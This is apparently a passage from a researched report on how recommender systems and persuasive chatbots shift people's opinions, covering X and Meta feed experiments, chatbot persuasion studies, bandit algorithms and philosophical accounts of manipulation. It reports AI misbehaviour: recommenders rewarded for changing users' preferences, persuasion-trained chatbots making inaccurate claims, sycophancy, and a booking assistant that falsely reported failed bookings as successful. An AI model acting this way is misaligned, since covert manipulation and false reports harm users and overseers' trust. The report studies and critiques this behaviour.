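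### Design changes and their costs

A direct remedy is to penalize preference shift during training, as in the last row of the table above. Engagement fell by 30%, to below the level of the short-horizon recommender, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. The penalty also discourages changes that users would welcome, such as discovering a new kind of music, unless those changes would have happened under the baseline.

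*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead removes the reward for changing people. In its illustration, a program can take a long path to an ice cream for a reward of 1, or a short path for a reward of 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river. The new objective calculates rewards as if the person were still on the path, so the program gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the program takes the short path. A recommender with this kind of objective could follow changes in taste but would gain nothing by causing them.

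Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on Krueger and colleagues' news site. Accuracy stayed about the same and training took less than 15% longer. Users' interests drifted more slowly but still drifted, because these users become more interested in anything they see, even random articles. Removing the incentive therefore makes a system safe only if its unintended influence is harmless. The method also requires an estimate of what people's preferences would have been without the system's influence. Experiments alone can't supply this estimate over more than one step, so designers must rely on assumptions they can't test.

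Shortening the horizon is simpler, but it can make a system less useful. According to *RecoMind* (2025), optimizing for immediate responses can lead to repetitive and narrow recommendations. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues try to recover some of the lost foresight by having an overseer score each action for its expected future usefulness. Training never uses what happens later, so the system has no incentive to pursue long-term plans that the overseer doesn't understand, but it also won't learn good plans of that kind. The method can't prevent harmful behavior that is rewarded in a single step, such as sycophancy, and its developers don't recommend it for today's systems.

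Krueger and colleagues also proposed rotating learners among separate groups of users, so that no learner benefits from the changes it has caused. This worked in their small tests but not on the simulated news site. Farquhar and colleagues found that rotation slowed the drift at first but eventually led to more drift, because it also made the recommender more accurate.

Some designers add rules about content. *RLNVR* (2025), which trains language models on engagement, includes quality requirements and diversity penalties because engagement alone may teach a model to write clickbait. Agarwal and Brown showed that variety can also help a recommender keep its regret low. But a diversity rule only limits what the system can do and doesn't remove its incentive to influence people. Some kinds of variety can also do harm. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, articles from the opposing side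 polarize users, so a rule requiring a politically balanced feed would have polarized them too.

Williams and colleagues tried adding examples of safe behaviour to chatbots' training data. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harm, but improved the chatbots' scores on standard safety tests. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In another, filtering stopped a booking assistant from falsely telling users that failed bookings had gone through, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking.

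All these remedies depend on a choice about whose preferences count when the system can change them. Using the preferences people start with seems safe, but Carroll, Foote and colleagues give a counterexample, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. They compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each:

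| What the system maximizes | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the user's preferences at that moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Satisfaction by the user's final preferences | Rewards any influence that makes people approve afterwards |
| Satisfaction by the user's initial preferences | Can lock people into old preferences or make them miserable |
| Satisfaction by the preferences the user would have had without the system | Can't help people improve on those preferences, and may still influence them |
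| Satisfaction at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | Often leaves the system almost nothing it may do |
| The next reaction only | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Satisfaction by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to justify that choice |
| Outcomes that every possible version of the user prefers to the system doing nothing | Often rules out everything except doing nothing |

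The last objective would protect Bob, since his original self rejects every conspiracy theory, even if his converted self would enjoy them. It would also stop a system from talking a conspiracy theorist out of his beliefs if he would object to losing them.

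## What experiments on real people show

Nadkarni and colleagues tested their steering policies only on simulated visitors. The results carry over to real people only if recommendations change opinions, the changes last, a dislike of one option helps the other, and an operator can learn the response rates while steering. Researchers have gathered evidence on each of these assumptions, mostly from experiments designed for other purposes.

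### Switching X's feed on and off

In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered these posts, hid some and added others from accounts they didn't follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without the company's involvement (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

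The researchers recruited active US users of X through the polling company YouGov, assigned each person at random to the algorithmic or chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey. Before the experiment, about three quarters had used the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and the rest had used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off, by comparing people who switched with people who had started on the same feed and stayed on it.

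| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 points | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 (not significant) |
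| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 (not significant) |

Recommendations can move some opinions. Switching them on for seven weeks raised the share of people who considered the Trump investigations unacceptable from 19.6% to 25.2%. However, the effects of switching them on were estimated from only 1,206 people, and the 95% interval for this increase is wide, from 0.8 to 10.2 percentage points. With this many questions, answers to a few could also shift by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. It moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (p = 0.004).

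Switching the algorithm off did not reverse these changes. Among the 3,759 participants who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had an estimated effect of +0.02 standard deviations on the combined index (the reported p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.06). If the estimate for switching on is accurate, a full reversal would have been −0.12, so the study had enough participants to rule out a reversal of more than about a quarter of that size.

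Gauthier and colleagues propose that the accounts people follow explain this result. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic one contained 58% fewer posts from news organizations and 27% more from political activists. Conservative posts were 20% more likely to appear in it, and liberal posts 3% more likely. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, and users still follow those accounts after the algorithm is turned off. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who never had.

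This differs from persistence in the two urn models, where an opinion stays where the last reaction left it. On X, the newly followed accounts keep sending people posts. The final survey took place while people were still on their assigned feeds, so it can't show whether their new opinions would have lasted without those accounts. The distinction may not matter much to an operator, because if briefly promoting some content leads people to follow accounts that post more of it, the operator doesn't have to keep promoting it.

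The follow lists may not fully explain the results. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and more of them used X for news. Reweighting the sample to even out such differences left the results intact, but chronological users may also differ in ways nobody measured, such as how much they want to control what they see.

These results don't show that anyone built the feed to steer people. Posts in the algorithmic feed had, on average, nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. The simulations of unintended steering suggest that a system optimized only for engagement could produce the same political shift. Gauthier and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

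### The null results on Facebook and Instagram

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes and level of polarization didn't detectably change.

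Other experiments in the same collaboration had similar results. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, attitudes did not change when researchers showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts.

A null result from switching off a feed algorithm doesn't rule out political influence, because the algorithm may have influenced people and its influence may have persisted after the switch-off. The Meta experiments can't distinguish this from the algorithm never having influenced anyone. The X experiment can, for X, because some of its participants were switching the algorithm on. Facebook's algorithm may still have had no effect in 2020, since the two companies' platforms differ in content and in what their owners want from them. Gauthier and colleagues call for switch-on experiments elsewhere.

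In other experiments, people left Facebook altogether. Deactivating accounts in 2018 reduced political polarization. Deactivating them during the 2020 election reduced reported net votes for Trump, but this effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. These results fit the explanation based on follow lists, because people who leave a platform also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow there.

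Party identity and hostility towards the other party didn't change in the X or Meta experiments, but opinions on current events did change on X. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that identities are harder to shift over a short period. But they cite another experiment on X in which researchers changed how users felt about the other party by moving posts expressing partisan hostility up or down the feed. That experiment is closer to deliberate steering than the comparison of X's two standard feeds, and it shows that a feed redesigned for a particular effect can change feelings that X's own algorithm didn't.

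### Conversations with a persuasive chatbot

A recommender influences people by selecting what they see, while a chatbot can also write the arguments itself. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, the largest study of the subject so far.

Hackenburg and colleagues asked adults in the UK to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discuss it with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and then rate it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In the average condition, the chatbot moved people 9.4 points towards its side.

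The researchers varied several features of the chatbots to find out what makes them persuasive:

| Change to the chatbot | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.3 points |
| Extra training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 points |
| Extra training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | 1.6 points |
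| Tailoring the conversation to the individual | 0.4 points |

The extra training, known as post-training, used records of earlier conversations to favour replies likely to change minds. It increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and the instruction to use facts increased it by 27%. The training raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their developer's post-training differed in effect by 3.5 points, slightly more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

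Tailoring helped less than the steering model would suggest. In the restaurant town, the limiting target share rises from 0.67 to 0.80 when the guide can see each visitor's type. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their chatbots far more than a type, including people's initial opinions, their reasons and, in some conditions, their age, education and party, but none of their tailoring methods added more than one point. The cases differ somewhat because the guide uses types to decide which option to show, while the chatbots always argued for the same side. Still, the steering model's illustrative figures may exaggerate how much an operator gains from knowing who people are.

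The most persuasive chatbots were also less accurate. Persuasiveness rose by about 0.3 points with each checkable claim a chatbot made. But when the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions shifted opinions by 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

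In one condition, the researchers told a chatbot to make up information, and it became no more persuasive, so falsehoods may not be what persuades people. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government institute that helped run the study, suggests that a chatbot pushed to produce many facts may run out of reliable ones. If so, an operator who selects only for persuasion would get more false claims without asking for them.

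### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. The effect had faded to between 36% and 42% of its original size, which is still a durable change for a nine-minute conversation. Neither urn model includes this kind of fading.

How much this limits a long campaign depends on whether the effect keeps fading after the first month. Suppose an operator repeats the conversation every month, each conversation has the same immediate effect, and 40% of that effect is left a month later. If the remainder keeps fading at the same rate, the total levels off at about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation. If the remainder is permanent, the total after the twelfth conversation is 5.4 times the effect of a single one, as long as people don't reach the end of the scale. One follow-up can't distinguish between these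 possibilities.

Opinions can also drift back within a conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every chatbot message instead of only at the beginning and end. Of the 84 people whose answers they grouped by pattern, 44 barely changed their opinion. The other 40 shifted substantially early on and then drifted partway back. An operator who recorded only the first reaction would overestimate the effect on the second group.

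Participants in these studies were also paid volunteers. AISI points out that the largest effects came from long, dense discussions, which people may not choose to have with a chatbot in everyday life. A recommender has an advantage because people open their feeds anyway.

### Whether a disliked message helps the other side

One counterintuitive policy from the steering model is to hide the target option and show its rival instead. This works only if enough dislikes of one option turn into support for the other. Psychologists and political scientists study a related effect, called *backlash* or *backfire*, in which people who see a message move away from the position it promotes.

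In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's side moved the most. They shifted 15.2 points towards it in the average condition, compared with 9.4 for all participants, and 26.5 points with the most persuasive combinations. Part of the difference may be because people who already agree have less room to move. Even so, if backlash were the usual response to an unwelcome message, it should appear in this group, and an average shift of 15 points in the intended direction is hard to reconcile with that.

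On X, switching on the algorithm nearly doubled the share of conservative posts in the political content that Democrats saw, from 5.4% to 9.3%. It had little effect on their views, and the effects came from Republicans and independents. The sample is too small to compare these groups reliably, but Democrats seem to have been indifferent to the conservative posts rather than to have reacted against them.

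Some evidence points the other way. In an experiment with Facebook users in Kenya and Nigeria, people's intention to share false posts was 0.8 percentage points higher when a list of related articles appeared beneath them. The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 3.0, so the true effect could easily be zero or a small reduction. The researchers mention that Facebook had observed backfire effects from similar measures.

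These experiments can't settle the matter, because they measure averages, which can hide people who move away from a message if more people move towards it. The experiments also test reactions to arguments and posts, whereas the steering model describes what people do after trying something and disliking it. Someone who has a bad meal may well try the restaurant across the street next, even if hearing a bad argument wouldn't make them switch to the opposing party.

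An operator or auditor could test the advice by showing the target to one random group and the rival to another, then comparing support for the target in the two groups some time later. If the steering model is right about a population like C, the group that saw only the rival should end up with more supporters of the target. Until someone finds such a population, the evidence favours showing people the target, as advertisers already do with their products.

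### A bandit that chose the messages

The experiment in Kenya and Nigeria also tested whether a bandit algorithm can learn what works on real people. In *Battling the coronavirus 'infodemic' among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria*, Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2024) wanted to discourage people from sharing false claims about COVID-19 cures without discouraging them from sharing true information. They recruited 15,292 Facebook users through advertisements and surveyed them with a Messenger chatbot.

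The first 4,761 people took part in a learning stage. The researchers tested seven messages for users, such as a reminder to think about accuracy or a list of tips for spotting false news, and four kinds of label for posts. With the option of no message or no label, this gave 40 combinations. A version of Thompson sampling assigned each person a combination, using their characteristics as the context and updating after each batch of participants.

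Each person then saw two true and two false posts and said whether they would share them publicly or privately. Each intention to share a false post scored −1, and each intention to share a true one scored +0.5. The average score under the bandit was −0.445. Offer-Westort and colleagues estimate that assigning all the combinations with equal probability would have given −0.456. The difference corresponds to about 1% less sharing of misinformation and is not statistically significant (p = 0.74). The researchers suggest that the algorithm may have acted on misleading early results.

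The effects were also small, which made learning difficult. In the second stage, with 10,531 new people, the accuracy reminder improved the score by 0.066 compared with no message. The reported standard errors imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1.4. By a standard calculation, detecting a difference of 0.066 with 80% probability takes about 7,000 people per message, or about 4,500 after adjusting for their earlier answers. The learning stage had 4,761 people for all 40 combinations. In the restaurant town, where type 2 visitors' success rates are 0.2 and 0.4, the same calculation gives about 80 visitors per option.

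The bandit helped the researchers choose which messages to test in the second stage. In that stage, the accuracy reminder cut the intention to share false posts from 46.6% to 44.3%, with no detectable effect on true posts. The researchers also used first-stage data to build a policy that picked one of four messages for each person. This policy reduced the intention to share false posts by 2.0 percentage points, which was no better than giving everyone the accuracy reminder.

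A simpler policy, which chose only between the reminder and the tips, reduced false sharing by 3.3 points. About a fifth of participants, who had lower digital literacy on average, did better with the tips. This suggests that there are different types of user and that an operator can benefit from telling them apart, but the researchers had not preregistered this analysis. They also estimated the policy's effect from participants who happened to receive the message it would have chosen, and never put the policy into use.

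*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) reanalyses the same data to find when each option could have been ruled out as the best. Its method lets researchers check the results continuously without raising the risk of a false conclusion. It ruled out two of the eight options, the training video and tips from a fact-checking organization, after about 1,000 people, but ruled out sending no message only after about 13,000. By the end, it had not ruled out the accuracy reminder, the Facebook tips or a pledge to share responsibly. An operator can therefore discard bad messages quickly but may need a very large population to find the best of several good ones.

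*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024) describes trials of accuracy reminders on 33 million Facebook users and 75,763 Twitter users. On Facebook, the reminder made people who had shared misinformation the week before 2.6% less likely to share it again within the next hour. The trials measured actual sharing instead of intentions, and the effect was about as small as in the survey.

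In the Kenya and Nigeria experiment, each person received one treatment and answered immediately, so no reaction affected who came next or how people responded later. The experiment therefore tested learning in a population that stays the same. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* also assumes that the population stays the same, and warns that this assumption may fail if the population changes or if repeated messages lose their novelty.

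People can also learn to resist. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants first played the part of a language model in training, as a lesson in how such systems work. Their odds of being persuaded by an AI were then 42% lower, so if half of people would normally be persuaded, about 37% would be after the lesson. The result is only just significant (p = 0.045), but it shows why an operator can't treat response rates measured today as permanent, since they may fall if the public learns how a steering system works.

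### Practice on simulated people

Experiments on thousands of people are slow and expensive, so several research groups have trained persuasive chatbots using other language models to play the listener. The gains look much larger than those on people. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model that won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, compared with 25.8% for the best model without this training.

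When Liu and colleagues tested the trained persuader on three simulated listeners, its success rate ranged from 45% to 75%, so changing the listener made about as much difference as the training had. The listeners also follow rules that the researchers wrote. For example, a listener becomes permanently resistant to a strategy that the persuader has used more than twice without progress. The researchers based these rules on psychological theories, but they describe the exact thresholds as their own design choices and leave open whether the persuader would work on people.

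Two other projects also didn't try to persuade real people. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used people only as judges. Forty-five people read conversations between two models and said whether the listener's changes of mind were reasonable. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) trained a model to raise money for charity, partly on simulated donors, and tested it on simulated donors too. In the paper's sample conversation, the fundraiser asks how much the donor would like to give, and the donor responds by asking the fundraiser for two dollars.

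*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight language models on arguments from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes it. The researchers paired each successful reply with an unsuccessful one and asked the models, playing the original poster, whether each reply would change their mind. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

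The models erred by favouring replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas people were more likely to be persuaded by replies that brought in new content. A chatbot trained on such listeners could wrongly learn to repeat people's own words back to them. The models' judgments also matched one another considerably more than they matched people's. A persuader that succeeds on several different models, as Liu and colleagues' did, may therefore have learned something that is true of language models but not of people. Newer models may come closer to human judgments, but confirming this would require a new comparison with people.

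Better simulations may be possible. Moore and colleagues built a simulated listener that keeps an explicit record of its beliefs and updates them after each argument. On a 0 to 100 scale of human-likeness, it scored 81, while real people scored 80 and an ordinary language model scored about 65. However, a language model assigned these scores, which is a weakness given what Chen and colleagues found. The choice of simulated listener also changed which persuaders looked best. One naive persuader appeared to succeed with the ordinary listener but to push the improved one slightly in the wrong direction.

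The best steering policy depends on a real population's response rates, which simulated listeners can't supply. Hackenburg and colleagues instead trained on conversations with people and measured the results on other people. Their gains from training were a few points at most.

### The assumptions compared with the evidence

| Assumption | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations move opinion | Gauthier and colleagues moved views on current events by about 5 to 7 points, but not party identity. | Supported for some opinions on one platform |
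| Effects last | Switching X's algorithm off reversed nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues found about 40% of a chatbot's effect after a month. | Partly supported; continued exposure may explain the result on X |
| A dislike helps the rival option | People who disagreed with a chatbot moved towards its side, and Democrats on X hardly moved. | No support on average; untested for products people try and dislike |
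| An operator can learn response rates in use | The bandit of Offer-Westort and colleagues gained about 1% over equal assignment, which was not significant. | Plausible for large differences, slow for small ones |
| Response rates stay fixed | A short lesson lowered the odds of persuasion by 42% in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. | Doubtful over a long campaign |
| Knowing a person's type helps a great deal | Tailoring added 0.4 points to chatbots' effects, and 1.0 point to the effect of accuracy reminders in an unregistered analysis. | Small gains so far |
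| Simulated listeners can replace people | The models tested by Chen and colleagues predicted real changes of mind only slightly better than chance. | Not supported |

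## When steering a population is wrong

*Influencing Bandits* contains no ethical discussion. Nadkarni and colleagues praise their algorithm for getting roughly 80% of a population to prefer the target option, which they call a "healthy majority". Agarwal and Brown mention echo chambers and polarization as harms that many platforms want to avoid. But when they ask whether a recommender can "manipulate" a user, they mean whether it can produce any chosen preferences under the equations.

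No calculation can settle whether an operator may steer people. Getting from "this policy raises the target share" to "this policy is wrong" takes a moral premise, and philosophers disagree about which one is right. The mathematics can supply the facts to which such a premise applies:

- The objective counts only the target's supporters. It has no term for what users want or for whether the target deserves support, so the formulas work as well for a scam as for cancer screening.
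- The best policy may mostly show people things they dislike, as in population C.
- An operator who doesn't know the response rates learns them by experimenting on users.
- How the system treats people depends on their present opinion. In population D, a visitor who comes round to restaurant 1 goes from liking 60% of the guide's recommendations to liking 10%.
- Early influence can be hard to undo.

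### Two campaigns on one app

A hypothetical social app for local news has a million users in one EU country and ranks posts from publishers and users. In one case, a public health agency pays the app to raise the share of users who intend to get a flu vaccine. In the other, a political party pays it to raise the share who intend to vote for the party.

Both campaigns use the same software. It infers from what people read whether they lean towards the target, tests different posts on each type of reader, and then shows each type the posts that add the most supporters. Every post is true, and nothing on the screen mentions the campaign.

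Many people will feel that the party is doing something worse than the agency. Philosophers have offered at least four accounts of what could be wrong here, and not all of them support that feeling.

### Influence that people can't see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Someone who persuades you openly offers arguments or incentives and leaves the decision to you. Someone who coerces you leaves you only one acceptable option, but you know it. Someone who manipulates you influences your decision without your awareness, so you act on someone else's plan while believing it to be your own. Manipulation usually exploits a weakness in how people decide, and it is more worrying the more closely it is tailored to the individual.

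One of their examples closely resembles the vaccination campaign. You plan to spend the evening drinking martinis, although you agree you shouldn't drink. Your friends know you worry about your weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You read the articles and stay sober. Susser and colleagues hold that your friends have manipulated you, even though you made the decision you consider better. In their view, friends who openly parade martinis in front of you haven't manipulated you, even if they tempt you into a worse decision.

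By this standard, true posts and good results don't excuse the health agency. It also doesn't matter that some readers would have got vaccinated anyway, because the wrong is interfering with how people make up their minds, whatever they decide. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even if a decorator would do it better.

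The agency could fix much of this with a label. Susser and colleagues discuss the graphic health warnings on cigarette packets, which work partly through fear and disgust. Smokers don't need to know the psychology, because they can guess roughly who put the pictures there and why. The same pictures would be manipulative if the alcohol industry had secretly paid officials to introduce them, hoping that smokers would turn to drink. So a label such as "The health agency pays us to promote flu vaccination" would probably be enough, provided the app then does what readers expect.

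It would not be enough for the software to follow the rule for population C and hide the target. The app would then show people weak posts against vaccination to put them off the anti-vaccination side. Readers who knew about the campaign would take those posts as a sign of balance, so the label would make the deception more effective.

The party's campaign fails the same test, and more is at stake. Susser and colleagues discuss Cambridge Analytica, a political advertising firm that said it used what it knew about voters to "target their inner demons". They judge this manipulative even though nobody knows how well it worked. They also argue that hidden influence on votes calls for a stronger response than hidden influence on purchases, because it threatens collective as well as individual self-government. The underlying worry, according to *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021), is that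 democratic legitimacy depends on consent, which manipulation appears to undermine.

On this account, influence is manipulation only if someone intentionally hides it. A recommender that shifts political opinion as a side effect of maximizing clicks is therefore not manipulating anyone, however large the shift. But an operator who discovers the shift and conceals it does meet the condition of intent.

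Critics reply that much manipulation happens in the open. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. He is obviously trying to make her feel guilty, and she cancels the trip. In Klenk's own example, Zaire, an expert in online marketing, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows why and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

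Klenk adds that if manipulation requires an unaware victim, people can prevent it by noticing it. This view makes being manipulated look partly like the victim's failing and encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators.

Susser and colleagues answer cases like the guilt trip by saying that the father has coerced his daughter if she can't resist the pressure, and that if she can, she has acted on a bad reason but the decision is still hers. That doesn't work well for Zaire, because nobody is coercing her and seeing the same kind of advertisement many times is hardly a reason. They have a better answer to Klenk's second complaint, because they judge *manipulative practices*, meaning strategies that a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation. The party's campaign therefore doesn't become acceptable because a few alert readers see through it.

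Zaire's case suggests that a person can know all about a feed and still be worn down by it, so labeling a steering system may not make every method it uses acceptable.

Campaigns to steer opinion can be worth worrying about even if their effects are weak. A weak effect on each person can still decide a close election, and on the account of Susser and colleagues a practice can be wrong even when it often fails. The defence that such campaigns are too weak to matter does have some evidence behind it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Michael Phillips used a large body of evidence to argue in 1997 that critics of advertising vastly overestimate its power, and recent experiments found only small gains from tailoring messages.

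### Influence that ignores reasons

Klenk instead defines manipulation as *careless* influence. An operator acts manipulatively if it uses some method to get people to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the method reveals to them any reasons they have for doing so. This definition applies whether or not people notice.

Under this definition, a method is manipulative if the operator would have chosen it even if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk's example is the notifications sent by Headspace, a meditation app. They are manipulative if the designers would have sent them just to keep people using the app, but not if the designers chose them because they show users why it is worth meditating.

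An older account by Noggle is narrower than Klenk's, which requires only that the manipulator not care whether people get things right. As *Interpersonal Manipulation* summarizes it, Noggle's manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion, for example by making them believe something the manipulator thinks is false or fear something the manipulator thinks is harmless.

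An advertisement from Lyndon Johnson's 1964 US presidential campaign illustrates the difference. It showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and implied that Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, was likely to start a nuclear war. Noggle notes that people often cite it as a paradigm of manipulation, although it is difficult to find anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. If Johnson's team believed Goldwater was that dangerous, they were trying to produce what they thought was the right emotion, so the older account doesn't condemn them. Klenk's account does condemn them if they would have used the explosion whether or not it gave voters any reason to be afraid.

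A steering algorithm is careless in Klenk's sense unless someone prevents it, because it records reactions and is rewarded only for support for the target. It will choose a photograph of a coffin over a post that explains how well the vaccine works if the photograph converts more people. Chatbots trained to persuade become less accurate, as one would expect when messages are selected this way.

Klenk suggests that most AI systems may be unable to influence people in any other way, since they can't understand causes, let alone reasons. This is true of the bandits described here, which store only counts of likes and dislikes. It is much less clearly true of current language models, which can state reasons and compare them. In either case, people decide what the system may show, and they can take reasons into account even if the software doesn't.

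The agency could ask doctors to approve posts in advance, accepting only those that give readers information relevant to deciding whether to get vaccinated, such as the risk of flu at their age, the vaccine's side effects or the opening hours of a clinic. The algorithm would then choose only among approved posts. The agency would also need a rule that certain facts reach every reader, because the algorithm could still learn to withhold the post about side effects from everyone it would put off.

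The party could do the same with its policy arguments. On Klenk's account, a party that lets an algorithm choose among honest arguments behaves better than an agency that lets it choose among pictures of coffins. The account is about methods and gives no special weight to the target, so it can't by itself justify the feeling that the party's campaign is worse.

An obvious objection to Klenk's definition is that it counts far too much as manipulation. Most sellers don't care whether their advertising reveals reasons, and neither does a parent who gets a toddler dressed by turning it into a race. Klenk accepts that these cases count. On his view the word only describes a kind of influence, and whether an instance of it is wrong is a separate question. He suspects that manipulation is often permissible, as with young children.

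The reply is consistent, but it gives a reviewer only half an answer. The other half could be that adults can usually understand reasons, so anyone who influences them by other means needs a justification. The agency might have one during a severe outbreak, when there is no time to explain. A justification for the party is hard to find, because an election is supposed to collect the voters' own reasons.

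### Every arrangement steers

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein start from the observation that nobody can present a choice neutrally. A cafeteria has to put some dish at eye level, and customers take more of whatever is there. A surgeon can truthfully say either that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die, but patients are more likely to agree to it after hearing the first. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes behaviour without removing options or significantly changing their cost.

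The same is true of a feed, since some post has to come first. Even chronological order favours people who post often. If all arrangements steer, steering can't be wrong in itself, and the question is how to do it well. Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to be easy to avoid and to make people better off, as people judge it themselves. They also want planners to use only methods they would be willing to defend in public.

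The vaccination campaign passes if it is labelled and readers can turn it off, since most people would rather not have flu and the agency can defend its methods in public. The party fails because of its purpose. An election exists to find out what voters think is good for them, so the party can't appeal to their judgement before they have given it, even if it sincerely believes that its victory would be good for them. It would probably fail on openness too, since few parties would announce that they pay to rank people's news. A party worker who knocks on doors doesn't have this problem, because voters know what the visit is for and can close the door.

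The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a good counterexample to the argument from inevitability. Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. Similarly, the fact that every feed influences people doesn't justify using one to influence them on purpose.

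Thaler and Sunstein can accept this, because their case rests on the three conditions and Jones meets none of them. But the example shows that the need to rank posts somehow doesn't excuse ranking them for a sponsor, since the recommender could use the serving policy instead. Users give up the difference in satisfaction between the two policies, which is zero in population A and very large in population C.

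The conditions are also harder for a steering algorithm to meet than for a cafeteria. Susser and colleagues point out that most nudges are the same for everyone, whereas software can find and use each person's weak points. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls this "hypernudging". The agency would have to defend in public everything it shows to each person, and it may not even know what that is.

The other difference is that a reader who switches off a feed keeps the opinions it has given them, while a cafeteria customer who walks past the salad today is just as free to choose tomorrow. On X, readers who switched off the feed also kept following the accounts they had followed because of it. Being able to leave protects people much less after they have been influenced than before, which is an argument for asking them to opt in to a steering campaign instead of letting them opt out.

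### Earlier and later selves

A fourth approach is to ask whether the people who have changed would endorse the change. But a person may answer differently before and after the campaign, and it is hard to decide which answer should count.

The philosopher Jon Elster examined a related problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls such preferences *adaptive*, since people come to want what they can get. Satisfying an adaptive preference is weak evidence that someone is well off. Elster distinguishes adaptation from deliberately training oneself to want something else, because adaptation happens without the person's awareness. Steering resembles adaptation in this respect, except that an operator arranges the change.

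In the two-option model, surveying people afterwards can't show whether steering them was right, because converts will approve of any campaign that worked. A type 1 user prefers option 1 by definition, and a type 2 user prefers option 2, so every convert prefers the target. In population B, a type 2 visitor likes restaurant 2 on 70% of visits and restaurant 1 on 60%. After conversion to type 1, the same person likes restaurant 1 on 90% of visits and restaurant 2 on 40%, and is glad to have changed. Someone converted in the opposite direction also prefers their new favourite, although they like it on only 70% of visits and used to like the old one on 90%.

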